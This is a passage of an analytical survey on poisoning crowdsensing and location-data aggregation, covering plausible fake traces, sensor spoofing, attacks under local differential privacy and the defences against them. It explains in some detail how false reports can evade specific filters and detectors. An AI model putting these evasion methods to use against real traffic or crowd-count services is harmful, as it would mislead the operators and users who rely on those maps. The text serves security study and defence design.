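An attacker can make up for some of this ignorance by experimenting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Partially Observable Data Poisoning Attack in Crowdsensing Systems* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker with only a partial view, and uses a program that learns by trial and error. A public map supplies the feedback such a program needs, as it did for the researchers who inferred Waze's rule. However, failed attempts lower the weight of the accounts that made them.

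### Defences and the attacker who knows them

Fang and colleagues propose two defences, one of which is the median of weighted averages. The server sorts the reports on an item by value, splits the sorted list into a few groups, takes the weighted average within each group and publishes the median of those averages. A reporter's weight therefore counts only in its own group's average.

Suppose twelve honest phones measure noise on a street. Eleven report the values from 56 to 66 decibels, one each, and the twelfth, beside a building site, reports 90. Three false phones also report 90, which is within the honest range, and raise the plain mean from 63.4 to 68.7. If the defence splits the 15 readings, in order of size, into five groups of three, the middle group contains 62, 63 and 64, so the defence publishes 63.

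An attacker who knows the rule would report values just under 64 instead. One false report then falls in the middle group, where a high weight could pull the result almost to 64, but no three false values can push it higher. This attacker gains less than a decibel by knowing the defence. The protection is weaker where honest readings are widely spread, and it fails when more than 40 per cent of reports are false, because the false reports no longer fit into the top two groups. With four groups the limit is 25 per cent, because the median then averages the middle two.

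The published test used temperature forecasts for 88 American cities, with five groups and 30 per cent of the sources malicious. Because of the wide spread, the defended estimate still had an average squared error of 14.57, the square root of which is about 3.8 degrees.

The other defence, maximise influence of estimation, removes the reporters whose absence would change the estimates most. It reduced the error further, but the server was given the exact number of malicious reporters, which no real operator would know. The server averages each reporter's influence over all the items that reporter covered, so an attacker who knows this can dilute a large effect on one street with ordinary reports on many others. Whether the attacker then escapes removal depends on how much the honest reporters differ in quality, because an honest phone with a poor sensor also has a large influence.

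Fang and colleagues tested both defences only against false values computed for systems without them. *Robust Truth Discovery Against Data Poisoning in Mobile Crowdsensing* (Huang, Pan and Gong, 2019) has the same gap in its testing. It proposes filtering out bad sources before running CRH. The server compares every pair of sources to estimate each one's bias $b$ (its average error) and variance $\sigma^2$ (how much the error fluctuates), and removes any source for which $b^2 + \sigma^2$ exceeds a threshold.

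The experiment used temperatures in 30 American cities from 16 weather websites and added up to four malicious sources. With a threshold of 5, filtered estimates under attack were more accurate than unfiltered estimates without an attack, because the filter also removed some poor websites. A threshold that was too low removed good sources and made the estimates less accurate than the attack alone did, while a threshold of 50 removed no sources.

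An attacker who knows the threshold can easily evade it by concentrating the error in one city, because $b^2 + \sigma^2$ is the average squared error. A source that is correct in 29 cities and wrong by 12 degrees in the thirtieth scores about 144/30 = 4.8 and passes the filter. Beyond the threshold, only the range of honest readings for that city limits the error. Malicious sources can also collude by submitting identical values. The filter estimates variance from the differences between sources and assumes that their errors are independent, so it underestimates the variance of the colluding sources.

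More recent designs try to combine reliability with privacy, but the two goals conflict. *RDPP-TD*, from 2025, uses reputation to recruit workers and also lists it among the personal details that a system must not leak. Reputation is useful only if the server can recognise the same reporter over time, which a traffic service that protects its users' privacy tries to prevent. If the service changes a phone's identifier after every trip, it can judge the phone only by that trip's reports, and on an empty road there may be no other phones to compare it with.

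## What makes a false trace plausible, and why filters miss it

On an empty road, the operator has no other phones for comparison but can still check whether the movement is believable. There are at least five kinds of plausibility, and each takes different information to check. A trace is physically plausible if a vehicle could have produced its speeds and accelerations. It is geographically plausible if it follows roads and routes that people use, and behaviourally plausible if it fits a person's life, with a home, a job and reasons to stop. It should also agree with the phone's other sensors, such as the accelerometer, and with what the rest of the population is doing at that hour.

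A recording of a real trip passes nearly all of these tests. Suppose an attacker records a drive through the evening rush hour and sends it again at eleven the next morning with new time stamps. The speeds, roads and stops are realistic because they come from a real drive, and so are the accelerometer readings if the attacker recorded those as well. The trace looks wrong only when compared with other traffic, which is moving at 50 km/h while this car reports 10. If nobody else is on the road, the server can detect the replay only by keeping old traces and finding the match. Sending one recording from many devices is riskier for the attacker. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Trajectory Data* (2025) points out that a server can easily detect fake users who report too many identical traces.

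Honest traces can fail any of the tests. When a phone comes out of a long tunnel, its position may jump by a kilometre in a second. On an old map, a driver on a road that opened last week appears to be crossing a field. A phone that slides off the passenger seat records a sharp turn that the car never made. The first driver to reach the queue behind an accident sends a report that contradicts everyone else's recent reports, but it is the one a traffic service needs most.

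### Places and routines

Bindschaedler and Shokri (2016), in *Synthesizing Plausible Privacy-Preserving Location Traces*, turned the geographic and behavioural levels into numbers. They describe a person's movements by two sets of probabilities: the chance of being in each place at a given time of day, and the chance of going from each place to each other place. Two people are geographically similar if these probabilities agree, which usually means that they live in the same district and work in the same district. For behaviour, which Bindschaedler and Shokri call the semantic side, the method first relabels one person's places so that the two lives match as well as possible. In its simplest form, which ignores the moves between places, the semantic similarity of $u$ and $v$ is

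$$\text{sim}(u,v)=\sum_\tau \Pr(\tau)\,\max_\sigma \sum_r \min\left\{\pi_r^\tau(u),\ \pi_{\sigma(r)}^\tau(v)\right\},$$

where $\pi_r^\tau(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is in place $r$ during period $\tau$, and $\sigma$ pairs each of $u$'s places with one of $v$'s. If two people spend their days in different offices and their nights in different homes, the overlap without relabelling is 0. Once $\sigma$ pairs office with office and home with home, it is 1.

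Among 30 people living around Lausanne, most pairs had almost no geographic similarity, but many had high semantic similarity. Because most people have much the same routine, someone inventing a trace can easily copy a believable one and set it in new places.

Bindschaedler and Shokri used this to make fake traces that hide a real user. Their method starts from one person's day and replaces each place with the group of places that people use in the same way. It then picks a path through those groups that is probable given how the whole population moves, and discards any result that shares a location with the original day. To test the fakes, they let a user send the true location along with fake ones and ran an inference attack to pick out the true one. The attack missed the true location 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 30 to 75 per cent for four older methods that drew places at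 random or took random walks.

A random guess would be wrong 99.7 per cent of the time only if there were more than 350 candidates. Unless the users sent that many fakes, the attack picked fakes more often than chance would. This is probably because the generator and the attack both relied on the population's average movement, so a fake trace could easily look more typical than the real person's. A filter that removed the least typical traces would then remove honest people first. The result applies better to crowd counts than to traffic speeds, since these traces held one position every 20 minutes among 400 places and contained nothing about how fast anyone drove down a street.

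Bindschaedler and Shokri use a night-shift worker as an example of a person with a rare routine. To protect her privacy, their method releases a fake trace based on her routine only if enough other people in a separate dataset also work at night. A filter that rejects rare routines would discard her honest reports at an hour when few other phones are moving. It also would not stop an attacker who imitates an office worker.

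The similarity measure can also fail to distinguish a night worker from a day worker. If the night worker is at home all day and at work all night, the formula can match her home to the day worker's office and score the two routines as identical. Real schedules are rarely so symmetrical, because most people spend more hours at home than at work, but the example shows that a routine alone doesn't identify which place is home and which is work.

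### When the motion sensors agree

Phones contain accelerometers and gyroscopes, which measure acceleration and rotation without any outside signal, so a false route should conflict with their readings. *Security of GPS/INS based On-road Location Tracking Systems* (Narain, Ranganathan and Noubir, 2018) examines how often this happens when an employer tracks a driver's vehicle with a tamper-proof device. The driver can falsify the satellite signals but not the motion sensor readings.

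Such a driver needs to claim a route whose bends and turns match those of the route really driven. In a city built on a grid, many routes consist of straight stretches and right angles, so one drive fits many claims. The phone's sensors are also imprecise. In about 140 real drives with four models of phone, the team's accelerometer estimates of the distance between intersections ranged from a tenth of the true distance to five times as much. The gyroscope was much more accurate and measured three quarters of the turns to within 5.5 degrees. Based on these errors, the team assumed that a monitoring system would have to accept a real stretch between 0.2 and 3.3 times as long as the claimed one. A driver who claims to have gone 500 metres before turning could have gone anywhere from 100 to 1,650 metres.

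The team then simulated 1,000 trips of 1 to 21 kilometres in each of ten cities. In every city, at least a tenth of the trips could end as far as 30 kilometres from the reported destination without a detectable mismatch. In Manhattan and Chicago, the driver could reach more than 60 per cent of the land within the trip's radius, compared with about 20 per cent in the cities where the attack worked worst, which had less regular streets. Checking compass readings would have ruled out many of these routes, but the team also built a small electromagnetic device that gave a phone's compass a false heading.

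More accurate sensors greatly reduced the number of trips that allowed a deviation of more than 5 kilometres in Chicago and San Francisco, but they are bulky and cost thousands of dollars. A cheaper remedy, assigning drivers routes with unusual bends that few other roads share, also worked well in preliminary simulations. A traffic service cannot assign routes to its users, but it could treat matching gyroscope data from a winding road as stronger evidence than matching data from a street grid.

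Faking a route is easier with a Sybil device than it was for this driver, because a Sybil device has no real sensors whose readings could conflict with the route. The aggregator receives accelerometer readings only as numbers in a report, and software can calculate numbers that fit the false route. Checking the readings against the route therefore gives the attacker some extra work but proves little, unless something else shows that the readings came from real hardware.

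### Fake traces made for privacy

People can have legitimate reasons to send false positions, such as protecting their privacy. *Artificial Impostors* (2018) proposes invented traces that resemble real ones in their pattern of visits, so that a location service cannot filter them out and expose the user. The same trace can hide a person from an advertiser or poison a traffic map, and the server cannot infer the sender's motive from it. *Disguised as Privacy* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) studies poisoning that uses privacy protection as cover.

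*Mitigating Location Privacy Attacks on Mobile Devices using Dynamic App Sandboxing* (Narain and Noubir, 2018) presents MATRIX, a system that feeds false location traces to chosen apps on an Android phone. MATRIX generates a daily schedule and routes on real roads, with travel times from historical traffic data. It bases accelerations on the statistics of real drivers and adds noise like that of a satellite receiver. Narain and Noubir gave these traces to ten popular apps, including Waze, Google Maps, Foursquare and the location-based games Pokémon Go and Ingress, and none of them reacted.

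They then made the traces deliberately implausible. In one version the user moved five times too fast, for instance at 300 km/h in a 60 km/h zone, and in another the user made jumps of about a kilometre. Only Ingress detected either change, and it refused to award points. Waze and Google Maps navigated normally at five times the speed but became unstable when the user jumped, because they constantly recalculated the route. So in 2018 most of these apps did not visibly enforce even the reachability constraint. However, the test covered only what happened on the phone, and a server can accept a trace but leave it out of the map.

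People could not tell the difference either. Twelve students who knew the area's traffic labelled about 64 per cent of the real drives and 66 per cent of the synthetic ones as real. In a larger group of online workers, the 54 who caught all three obviously fake control traces did only slightly better, labelling 68 per cent of the real drives and 64 per cent of the synthetic ones as real.

Machine classifiers did slightly better. Narain and Noubir trained seven types on 400 real and 400 synthetic routes, using nine features such as maximum speed, idle time and average acceleration. Three put nearly every route in the same class. The best, a random forest (which combines the votes of many decision trees), recognised 63 per cent of the synthetic routes but also wrongly flagged 39 per cent of the real ones.

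The classifier is useless on a single trip, but it might be useful over many trips by one device. At these error rates, it would flag about 32 of 50 synthetic trips and about 20 of 50 real ones. If its mistakes were independent from trip to trip, a cut-off at 26 flagged trips would misjudge about 4 per cent of both honest and fake devices. The mistakes would not be fully independent, because a driver with an odd style drives that way on every trip. Even banning 4 per cent of honest users would be unacceptable. The method also requires linking fifty trips to one device, which a privacy-minded service avoids.

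These results are dated. The generators and detectors were simple by present standards, and 800 routes are very few for training a classifier. Better detectors would find flaws that the nine features miss, although better generators would remove some of those flaws.

### Poisoning with plausible mobility

*Garbage In, Garbage Out: Poisoning Attacks Disguised with Plausible Mobility in Data Aggregation* (Ping Zhao, Hongbo Jiang and colleagues, *IEEE Transactions on Network Science and Engineering*; summarised in a 2022 survey by Ramirez and colleagues) describes PALDA, an attack that sends poisoned locations, disguised as plausible movement, to a service that aggregates location data. PALDA chooses the locations by solving a min-max problem. The aggregator's parameters are set to minimise the error of the aggregate, while the attacker picks locations that maximise it and still move much as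 honest users do. Zhao and colleagues solved the problem with an iterative algorithm and proved that it converges. The attack should also work against other linear aggregation rules that can be split into separate contributions from each user, presumably including counts and means.

Zhao and colleagues simulated the attack on six mobility datasets. Three came from Microsoft Research Asia and covered Beijing, Hong Kong and Macau, two came from the location-sharing networks Gowalla and Brightkite, and one covered trucks in Athens. They compared PALDA with random false locations and with the Synthesizing attack, which is apparently based on Bindschaedler and Shokri's traces. With less than 20 per cent of the data poisoned, PALDA produced a much larger mean squared error than either.

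PALDA also evaded detection best. Both error rates rose, so more attackers passed as honest and more honest users were mistaken for attackers. This would be expected if the false traces resemble typical ones, leaving honest users with unusual movements as the outliers. Ramirez and colleagues report neither the size of these effects nor the detection method, so their experiment ranks three attacks but gives little indication of how much damage a real service would suffer.

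Their summary also suggests a defence that combines physical proximity to honest users with social relations, on the assumption that attackers have no social contact with honest users. Checking proximity alone would not work, because the users PALDA creates would probably be close to honest ones. The combined check might work on a social network like Gowalla, but a traffic service usually has no record of its users' friends, and collecting one to protect a speed map would not be worthwhile for the users. Newcomers to a town would also resemble attackers, and a fake account can acquire friends.

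The need for plausibility at least makes the attacker's calculation harder. TRAP, the attack in *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Trajectory Data*, has to build whole traces in which each point is reachable from the one before, and the fake users cannot all send the same trace. Listing every possible trace and choosing the best combination is practically infeasible, so TRAP uses a heuristic, which finds a good solution but doesn't guarantee the best.

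### Why a filter cannot always decide

No filter can catch every false trace if it uses only the contents of the reports, the attacker can imitate some honest population, and the server does not know the true state of the road.

Suppose 20 of 100 cars are false, and the server receives 52 slow reports and 48 fast ones. If all 20 false cars report slow speeds, then 32 of the 80 honest cars are slow, or 40 per cent. If the attacker is instead trying to hide congestion with 16 fast reports and 4 slow ones, then 48 honest cars are slow, or 60 per cent. Both cases produce the same data, so any rule that uses only those data must give the same answer. The true share of honest cars that are slow could be anything from 40 to 65 per cent, and a million cars in the same proportions would leave the same uncertainty.

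The general version compares two honest populations, $P$ and $Q$, which can be probability distributions over complete traces and not only over slow and fast. The attacker adds a fraction $\varepsilon$ of false traces, drawn from $A$ in one case and from $B$ in the other. The server receives identical data if

$$(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon A=(1-\varepsilon)Q+\varepsilon B.$$

For this to hold, $A$ must supply whatever is more common in $Q$ than in $P$, and $B$ the reverse. The size of either surplus is the total variation distance $D$, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any event. The attacker has enough false traces to fill the gap if $(1-\varepsilon)D\le\varepsilon$, or

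$$D\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

When 20 per cent of reports are false, the limit is 0.25, which is the width of the range from 40 to 65 per cent. When 5 per cent are false, it is about 0.05. At 50 per cent it reaches 1, the largest possible distance, so the attacker can make any two populations look alike.

All three assumptions can be challenged. An operator usually has more than the contents of the reports. The thousand invented cars on Waze, for example, shared one internet address, which more realistic traces would not have hidden. Radio measurements or records of meetings with other phones can also distinguish between two cases with identical reports. The defence then depends on the cost of faking this extra evidence, which is fairly low for spreading devices over many addresses but higher for being in the right place.

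It is also a strong assumption that an attacker can imitate real traffic perfectly. The false cars in Haifa fell far short of this, and a real attacker has to keep up with traffic that changes by the minute. *GeoRecover*, a method for repairing poisoned maps of crowd density, uses statistical differences between genuine and false data to estimate what share of the data is malicious. The attacker does have one advantage, since the mix of false and honest traces only has to look like a population that could have been there, even if the false traces don't match today's real drivers.

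On a single-lane road without room to overtake, cars at 50 km/h cannot keep passing cars at 5, so either all the cars are slow or all are fast. The distance between those two populations is 1, which means an attacker would need half of the reports to make them look the same. If the server receives a mixture of slow and fast reports, it can conclude that some are false and identify them by comparing them with the majority. Knowing how traffic behaves therefore gives the operator more protection than the general limit suggests. It helps less on a three-lane road with a bus lane, where slow and fast vehicles do travel side by side.

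Operators can sometimes check reported traffic against independent measurements from cameras and road sensors. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Transportation and Infrastructure-Enabled Defense Methods* (Wang, 2023) proposes using infrastructure for defense. The operator can detect a device that misreports its speed as it passes a sensor, but sensors cover only some roads, and an attacker can target the others. Historical speeds cover far more of the network, but an attacker can poison them too, as in Haifa.

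### What a filter still achieves

A filter can limit the effect of false reports even if it cannot identify them. If honest cars average $\mu$ and the server accepts only speeds above $a$, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of false reports can lower the mean by at most $\varepsilon(\mu-a)$. With 20 per cent false reports and a true mean of 50 km/h, raising the minimum accepted speed from 0 to 30 km/h reduces the largest possible drop in the mean from 10 km/h to 4 km/h.

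A narrower range gives smaller shifts but removes more honest cars. The table assumes that honest speeds follow a bell curve around 50 km/h with a standard deviation of 10 km/h. The last column shows the discarded honest cars separately, and the shifts leave out the small effect of discarding them.

| Lowest speed accepted (km/h) | Largest downward shift from 20% false reports (km/h) | Honest cars discarded | Mean with no attack (km/h) |
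|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | almost none | 50.0 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.1% | 50.0 |
| 30 | 4 | 2% | 50.6 |
| 40 | 2 | 16% | 52.9 |

With the filter's limit set at 40 km/h, the filter itself distorts the published speed more than the attacker can still distort it. The best limit depends on how likely an attack is, and having no limit may be best for a road that nobody has a reason to attack.

Filters on movement also raise the number of devices an attacker needs. An invented car moving at 0.5 metres per second, the speed used in most of the simulated attacks on Ingolstadt, reaches the end of a 200-metre street in under seven minutes. If the server rejects cars that circle or jump back, the attacker needs nine devices instead of one to keep an invented car on the street for an hour.

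The calculation for the speed range assumes that traffic is flowing normally, a weakness that matters more in practice than the discarded cars. Suppose an accident slows every honest driver to 10 km/h while false cars report 50 km/h. A server that accepts only speeds above 30 km/h then discards every honest report and publishes 50 km/h for a blocked road. The operator can avoid this by letting the range follow recent speeds, but patient colluders like those Banerjee and colleagues model can then gradually shift the range with false reports.

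## When privacy protection hides false reports

A range filter works only if the server can read the reports and honest reports are roughly accurate. Local differential privacy (LDP) breaks the second condition because honest phones add noise to their reports, so an inaccurate report is no longer a sign of malice.

The formal definition limits how much one message can reveal. A method $M$ of altering data satisfies $\varepsilon$-LDP if, for any two true values $x$ and $x'$ and any message $y$,

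$$\Pr[M(x)=y]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')=y].$$

A smaller privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. At $\varepsilon=1$, no location can be more than 2.7 times as likely as another to have produced a given message. At $\varepsilon=4$ the limit is about 55 times.

### The leverage of one false report

The simplest LDP method for a map is k-ary randomised response. Suppose a service divides a city into $k=100$ cells and asks each phone which cell it is in. The phone names its true cell with probability $p$ and each of the other 99 cells with probability $q$, where

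$$p=\frac{e^\varepsilon}{e^\varepsilon+k-1},\qquad q=\frac{1}{e^\varepsilon+k-1}.$$

At $\varepsilon=1$, $p$ is 2.7 per cent and $q$ is just under 1 per cent, so about 97 per cent of honest phones report a cell they are not in. A reachability check on these reports is useless, because an honest phone that stays still will usually report two different cells in a row.

With enough phones, the server can still estimate the crowd in each cell. If $n$ phones report and $C_v$ of them name cell $v$, the server subtracts the $nq$ reports it would expect from chance alone and scales up the rest. Zhan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation*, give the estimate as

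$$\tilde n_v=\frac{C_v-nq}{p-q}.$$

One more report naming $v$ raises both $C_v$ and $n$ by one, so the estimate rises by

$$\frac{1-q}{p-q}=\frac{e^\varepsilon+k-2}{e^\varepsilon-1}.$$

With 100 cells and $\varepsilon=1$, this is 100.7/1.72, or about 58.6 people. At $\varepsilon=4$ it is 152.6/53.6, or about 2.8.

An honest report that names $v$ adds 58.6 as well. But an honest phone randomizes which cell it names, so on average it adds exactly one person to its own cell and none to any other. A fake phone can skip the randomization and name $v$ every time. Each report also lowers the estimate for every cell it does not name by $1/(e^\varepsilon-1)$, or 0.58 people at $\varepsilon=1$. Over the other 99 cells that comes to 57.6, so a fake report raises the city's total by only one, and a check on the total does not detect it.

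In optimised unary encoding, the phone sends one bit for every cell on the map. It sets the bit for its true cell to 1 with probability 1/2, and each of the other bits to 1 with probability $1/(e^\varepsilon+1)$. A crafted message adds $2e^\varepsilon/(e^\varepsilon-1)$ people to the estimated count for each cell whose bit it sets to 1, regardless of how many cells the map has.

| Privacy parameter $\varepsilon$ | Randomised response, 100 cells | Randomised response, 1,000 cells | Unary encoding, each marked cell |
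|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 153.6 | 1,541 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 58.6 | 582 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 157 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 19.6 | 2.0 |

*People added to the estimate by one crafted report.*

In every column, stronger privacy gives each liar more influence. The 58.6 for randomised response overstates the danger for a well-run service. According to Zhan and colleagues, that method is the most accurate only for maps with fewer than $3e^\varepsilon+2$ cells, which means at most ten cells at $\varepsilon=1$. With 100 cells, a careful operator would choose unary encoding or something similar, for which the figure is 3.2. However, a crafted message can inflate 27 cells at once without having an unusual number of marks, because an honest message marks about 27 of the 100 cells on average.

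Stronger privacy also adds more noise, which hides the larger shift. Suppose a million phones are spread evenly over the 100 cells and use randomised response. A hundred crafted reports add about 5,900 people to the estimate for a cell of 10,000 at $\varepsilon=1$, and about 285 at $\varepsilon=4$. The shift is about twenty times larger under the stronger privacy setting, $\varepsilon=1$, but no easier to detect, because in both cases it is roughly one standard deviation of the estimate's random error.

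### Lying before or after the noise

All of these figures are for output poisoning, in which the attacker writes the message directly and skips the noise. In input poisoning, the attacker gives the app a false location and lets it add noise as usual. A fake phone that does this adds, on average, one person to the count for the cell it claims to be in, which is as much as it could add without privacy protection.

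Input poisoning is weak, but it can't be detected from the messages, because an honest phone in the claimed cell would send the same messages with the same probabilities. *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats its damage as the minimum that an attacker can always do. A realistic aim for a defence is to force attackers to use input poisoning instead of output poisoning.

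One defense is to make each phone prove that it added the noise properly. Zhan and colleagues describe a design by Song and colleagues in which phones commit to values in advance and prove cryptographically that they did not forge them. At $\varepsilon=1$ on the 100-cell map, enforcing honest noise would cut each liar's influence from 58.6 people to one. The design also adds rounds of communication, which burdens phones that report every few seconds.

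A less demanding measure is to have the server make some of the phone's choices. In local hashing, another common method, a hash function sorts the cells into a few groups and the phone reports a noisy group number. If phones choose their own hash functions, an attacker can look for one that puts all the target cells in the same group. Having the server assign the functions prevents this. Li and colleagues found attacks on this version much weaker, but their detector also had more trouble finding the fake users.

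### Poisoning whole traces

Cell counts don't show how people travel, so several LDP methods collect whole traces or pieces of them. TRAP, the attack in *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols for Trajectory Data* (March 2025), makes chosen stretches of route look popular. A travel agency could use it to promote its own tours, or a taxi company could fake traffic on a road to keep competitors' drivers off it.

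The attacker picks a set of target patterns, each a sequence of one or more places, and gives each a score. The score of a trace $\tau$ is

$$S(\tau)=\sum_{P}\text{score}(P)\cdot\text{count}(P,\tau),$$

where $\text{count}(P,\tau)$ is the number of times pattern $P$ occurs in the trace. With $n$ real and $m$ fake users, the attacker wants the fake traces that raise the average score over all $n+m$ traces as far as possible. The real traces are outside the attacker's control, so this comes down to making the fake ones score highly, and the attacker does not need to see anyone else's data.

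Each point in a fake trace has to be reachable from the one before it, and the traces have to vary. Most of the experiments set the top speed at 50 km/h, and the main ones allowed no two identical fake traces. The attacker also varies the lengths of the traces, based on a guess at how long the shortest and longest real ones are.

The number of reachable traces grows exponentially with their length. On a campus map of 262 buildings, listing all traces of four places took seven and a half minutes, and the program ran out of memory at five. TRAP extends its candidates by one reachable place at a time and discards the unpromising ones at each step. Discarding by score alone could remove a trace that is one step from scoring, such as one that has just passed the station and the bridge when the target pattern is station, bridge, market. TRAP therefore groups candidates by how much of a target pattern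 they have just completed. It drops a candidate only if enough others score at least as well and are at least as close to completing a pattern. In the same seven and a half minutes, this prefix-suffix search produced traces of up to 183 places.

The team attacked four protocols that process traces after collection. They used seven datasets of up to about 5,000 real traces each, including taxi trips in Porto and check-ins in New York.

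| Protocol | What the phone sends | Output attack under stronger privacy |
|---|---|---|
| n-gram | a complete noisy trace | unchanged |
| ATP | a complete noisy trace | unchanged |
| PrivTC | one noisy place, pair or triplet of successive places | more effective |
| LDPTrace | noisy trip length, start, end and steps between cells | more effective |

With PrivTC and LDPTrace, the server uses the fragments to estimate how people move and then generates artificial traces from the estimates. A fifth protocol, RetraSyn, does something similar in real time, and TRAP worked against it too.

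When 20 per cent of all users were fake and sent crafted messages, the average score rose more than fourfold. The input attack, which put the same fake traces through the noise, raised it only slightly. Noise breaks up long patterns. In a few tests on check-ins in Chicago, the input attack lowered the score slightly.

For n-gram and ATP, the score rises because the attacker packs each fake trace with targets that are rare in honest ones. If a fifth of the traces are fake and the average score quadruples, the fake traces must score about 16 times as much as the honest ones. The leverage calculation does not explain this rise, because these protocols collect complete traces and do not scale anything up afterwards. A fake trace therefore counts as one trace at any privacy setting.

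For PrivTC and LDPTrace, where the server does correct for noise, the leverage effect appeared only when the team compared very different values of $\varepsilon$, up to 500 or 1,000. Values that high give practically no privacy. Between 0.1 and 5 there was no clear trend, partly because PrivTC uses a coarser map when privacy is strong, which also blurs the attacker's patterns.

A fake share of 20 per cent also takes many fake users, 1,250 for 5,000 real ones and 25,000 for 100,000. The attack stayed effective when the share varied between 15 and 25 per cent and when the attacker guessed the lengths of real traces badly, but the experiments do not show how effective it would be at one or two per cent.

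The team tried two simple defences. In the first, the server discarded any trace with more than 90 per cent of its places among the busiest tenth. This weakened the attacks slightly, but in some cases it strengthened them, presumably because the filter also removed many honest people who spend their days in busy places. The second, for PrivTC and LDPTrace, shifted and rescaled the estimates so that none was negative and they added up to one. It had little effect and in some cases also strengthened the attacks. A reachability check would not have helped, because TRAP builds only reachable traces.

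### Questions about an area

Often a customer asks only for the share of users inside a certain area, not for traces. Such a range query covers an interval in one or more dimensions, such as latitude and longitude. LDP protocols for range queries divide the data into a tree of ever smaller intervals or into several overlapping grids, estimate the share in each part and then adjust the estimates. Liao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols*, found that this adjustment can help the attacker.

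Estimates under LDP can be negative and rarely add up to exactly one. Many protocols repair this with a step called Norm-Sub, which subtracts the same amount $\delta$ from every estimate $f_i$ and sets negative results to zero, with $\delta$ chosen so that

$$\sum_i \max(f_i-\delta,\,0)=1.$$

Suppose four districts each hold 25 per cent of the users, and crafted reports push the estimate for one district to 130 per cent. Norm-Sub subtracts 30 points from each estimate and sets negative results to zero, which leaves the target district with 100 per cent and the others with nothing. Dividing all four estimates by their total would have given the target 63 per cent. Norm-Sub suits small random errors, but a large deliberate error in one district can wipe out the estimates for the others.

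Liao and colleagues worked out which messages exploit this best. Their fake users had 5 to 10 times as much influence on the answer as normal users. An influence of 5 means that if a tenth of the users are fake, they can raise the reported share from 10 to 60 per cent. In the grid protocol, nearly everyone appeared to be inside the target area once more than 15 per cent of users were fake. The attack had the least effect on a protocol without Norm-Sub, but that protocol also allows each user to send only one bit, so the comparison does not show whether Norm-Sub is the cause. The real datasets covered purchases, loans, salaries, payments and personality tests. The same mathematics applies to positions on a map, but the size of the effect may differ.

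The attack also beat a defence designed to detect it. In the tree protocol, the server can count the marks in each message and raise an alarm if too many messages have an unusual number. This always caught a simple attack that marked everything in the target range, and it caught the optimised attack about half the time. But when the attacker drew the number of marks at random from the distribution in honest messages, the alarm rate fell to around 5 per cent, the same as with no attack, and the damage was almost as great as before.

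### Hiding in the noise of a sensor reading

Noise also undermines truth discovery, which relies on honest reporters being more accurate than liars. Suppose phones measure temperatures within a 10-degree range and add Laplace noise to their readings. At $\varepsilon=1$, the noise has a standard deviation of 14 degrees. A fake phone that skips the noise and always reports 5 degrees too high is more accurate than most honest phones. If ten of a hundred phones do this at many locations, a plain mean is 0.5 degrees too high. CRH, the weighting method from the earlier examples, gives each fake phone about one and a half times the weight of an honest one, which raises the error to about 0.7 degrees.

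The attack in *Disguised as Privacy* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) makes false readings look like this kind of noise. It works for numerical data with Laplace or Gaussian noise. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to LDP-Based Privacy-Preserving Crowdsensing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024), by much of the same team, extends the idea to multiple-choice reports with randomised response.

The main test used the smile photographs from the studies of labelling attacks, where people choose between two answers. At $\varepsilon=1$, randomised response flips 27 per cent of honest answers. Even if people never made mistakes, a fake worker could lie about a quarter of the photographs and still agree with the truth as often as an honest worker's noisy answers do. The server then corrects for the noise by dividing by $p-q$, which also magnifies the lies. The division multiplies a deviation in the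 reported average by 2.2 at $\varepsilon=1$ but only by 1.1 at $\varepsilon=3$.

Zheng and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls 15 per cent of the workers, knows the noise and weighting methods, and has obtained the data of 30 per cent of the honest workers. When they lowered $\varepsilon$ from 3 to 1, the damage grew by 86.4 per cent. But they defined damage as the share of final answers that differ from the true ones, which includes mistakes that the noise would cause without an attacker. Some of the increase therefore comes from the extra noise that stronger privacy requires.

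Their defence searches for the group of workers whose removal would undo most of the shift. The server must be given the number of corrupt workers, which would rarely be available in practice, and the attacker's aim, which is to overturn the results. When the server had this information, lowering $\varepsilon$ from 2.8 to 1 reduced the detector's AUC by 23.2 per cent. AUC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen corrupt worker as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one.

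In a later study, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), *Defending Data Poisoning Attacks in DP-Based Crowdsensing*, the team gave the attacker more knowledge. The defender first commits to a test for malicious workers. The attacker sees the test, the noise method and the weighting method, and designs false readings that do as much harm as possible while passing. The defender chooses its test with this response in mind. For each worker $u$ the test adds up, over all items $i$,

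$$\Lambda(u)=\sum_i \log\frac{F^*_{a,i}(y_i^u)}{F_{b,i}(y_i^u)},$$

where $y_i^u$ is the worker's reading, $F_{b,i}$ the distribution of honest noisy readings and $F^*_{a,i}$ the defender's guess at the distribution of malicious ones. The server drops workers with a high total.

On a dataset of emotion ratings with $\varepsilon=0.1$ (very strong privacy), the defence reduced the attacker's gain by 182 under Laplace noise and by 95 under Gaussian noise. The gain is the sum of the squared shifts over all items, so the reductions alone do not show what fraction of the damage remained. The method also requires knowing the centre of the honest readings, which is the true value the server is trying to find. The algorithm finds a local solution of the game, so a better attack may exist. Still, a defence that works against attackers who know how it operates is more useful than one that works only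 against attackers who do not, as the range-query alarm showed.

### Detecting the attack and repairing the map

Li and colleagues study the more common problem of counting how many users are in each category. Their defender needs only the privacy parameter, the number of users and the messages. Their first detector exploits a weakness of early attacks on unary encoding, in which every fake message had exactly the expected number of marks. On the 100-cell map at $\varepsilon=1$, only about 9 per cent of honest messages have exactly 27 marks. If 5 per cent of users are fake and always send 27, the share among all messages rises to about 13.5 per cent. The detector looks for this surplus and checks which of the suspicious messages mark the same cells.

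Its F1 score against these attacks was about 0.8 in most cases, compared with 0.3 for an older method. F1 combines the share of flagged users who are fake with the share of fake users flagged, and a perfect detector scores 1. Processing a million messages took about two minutes, which is barely fast enough for a map that updates every two minutes.

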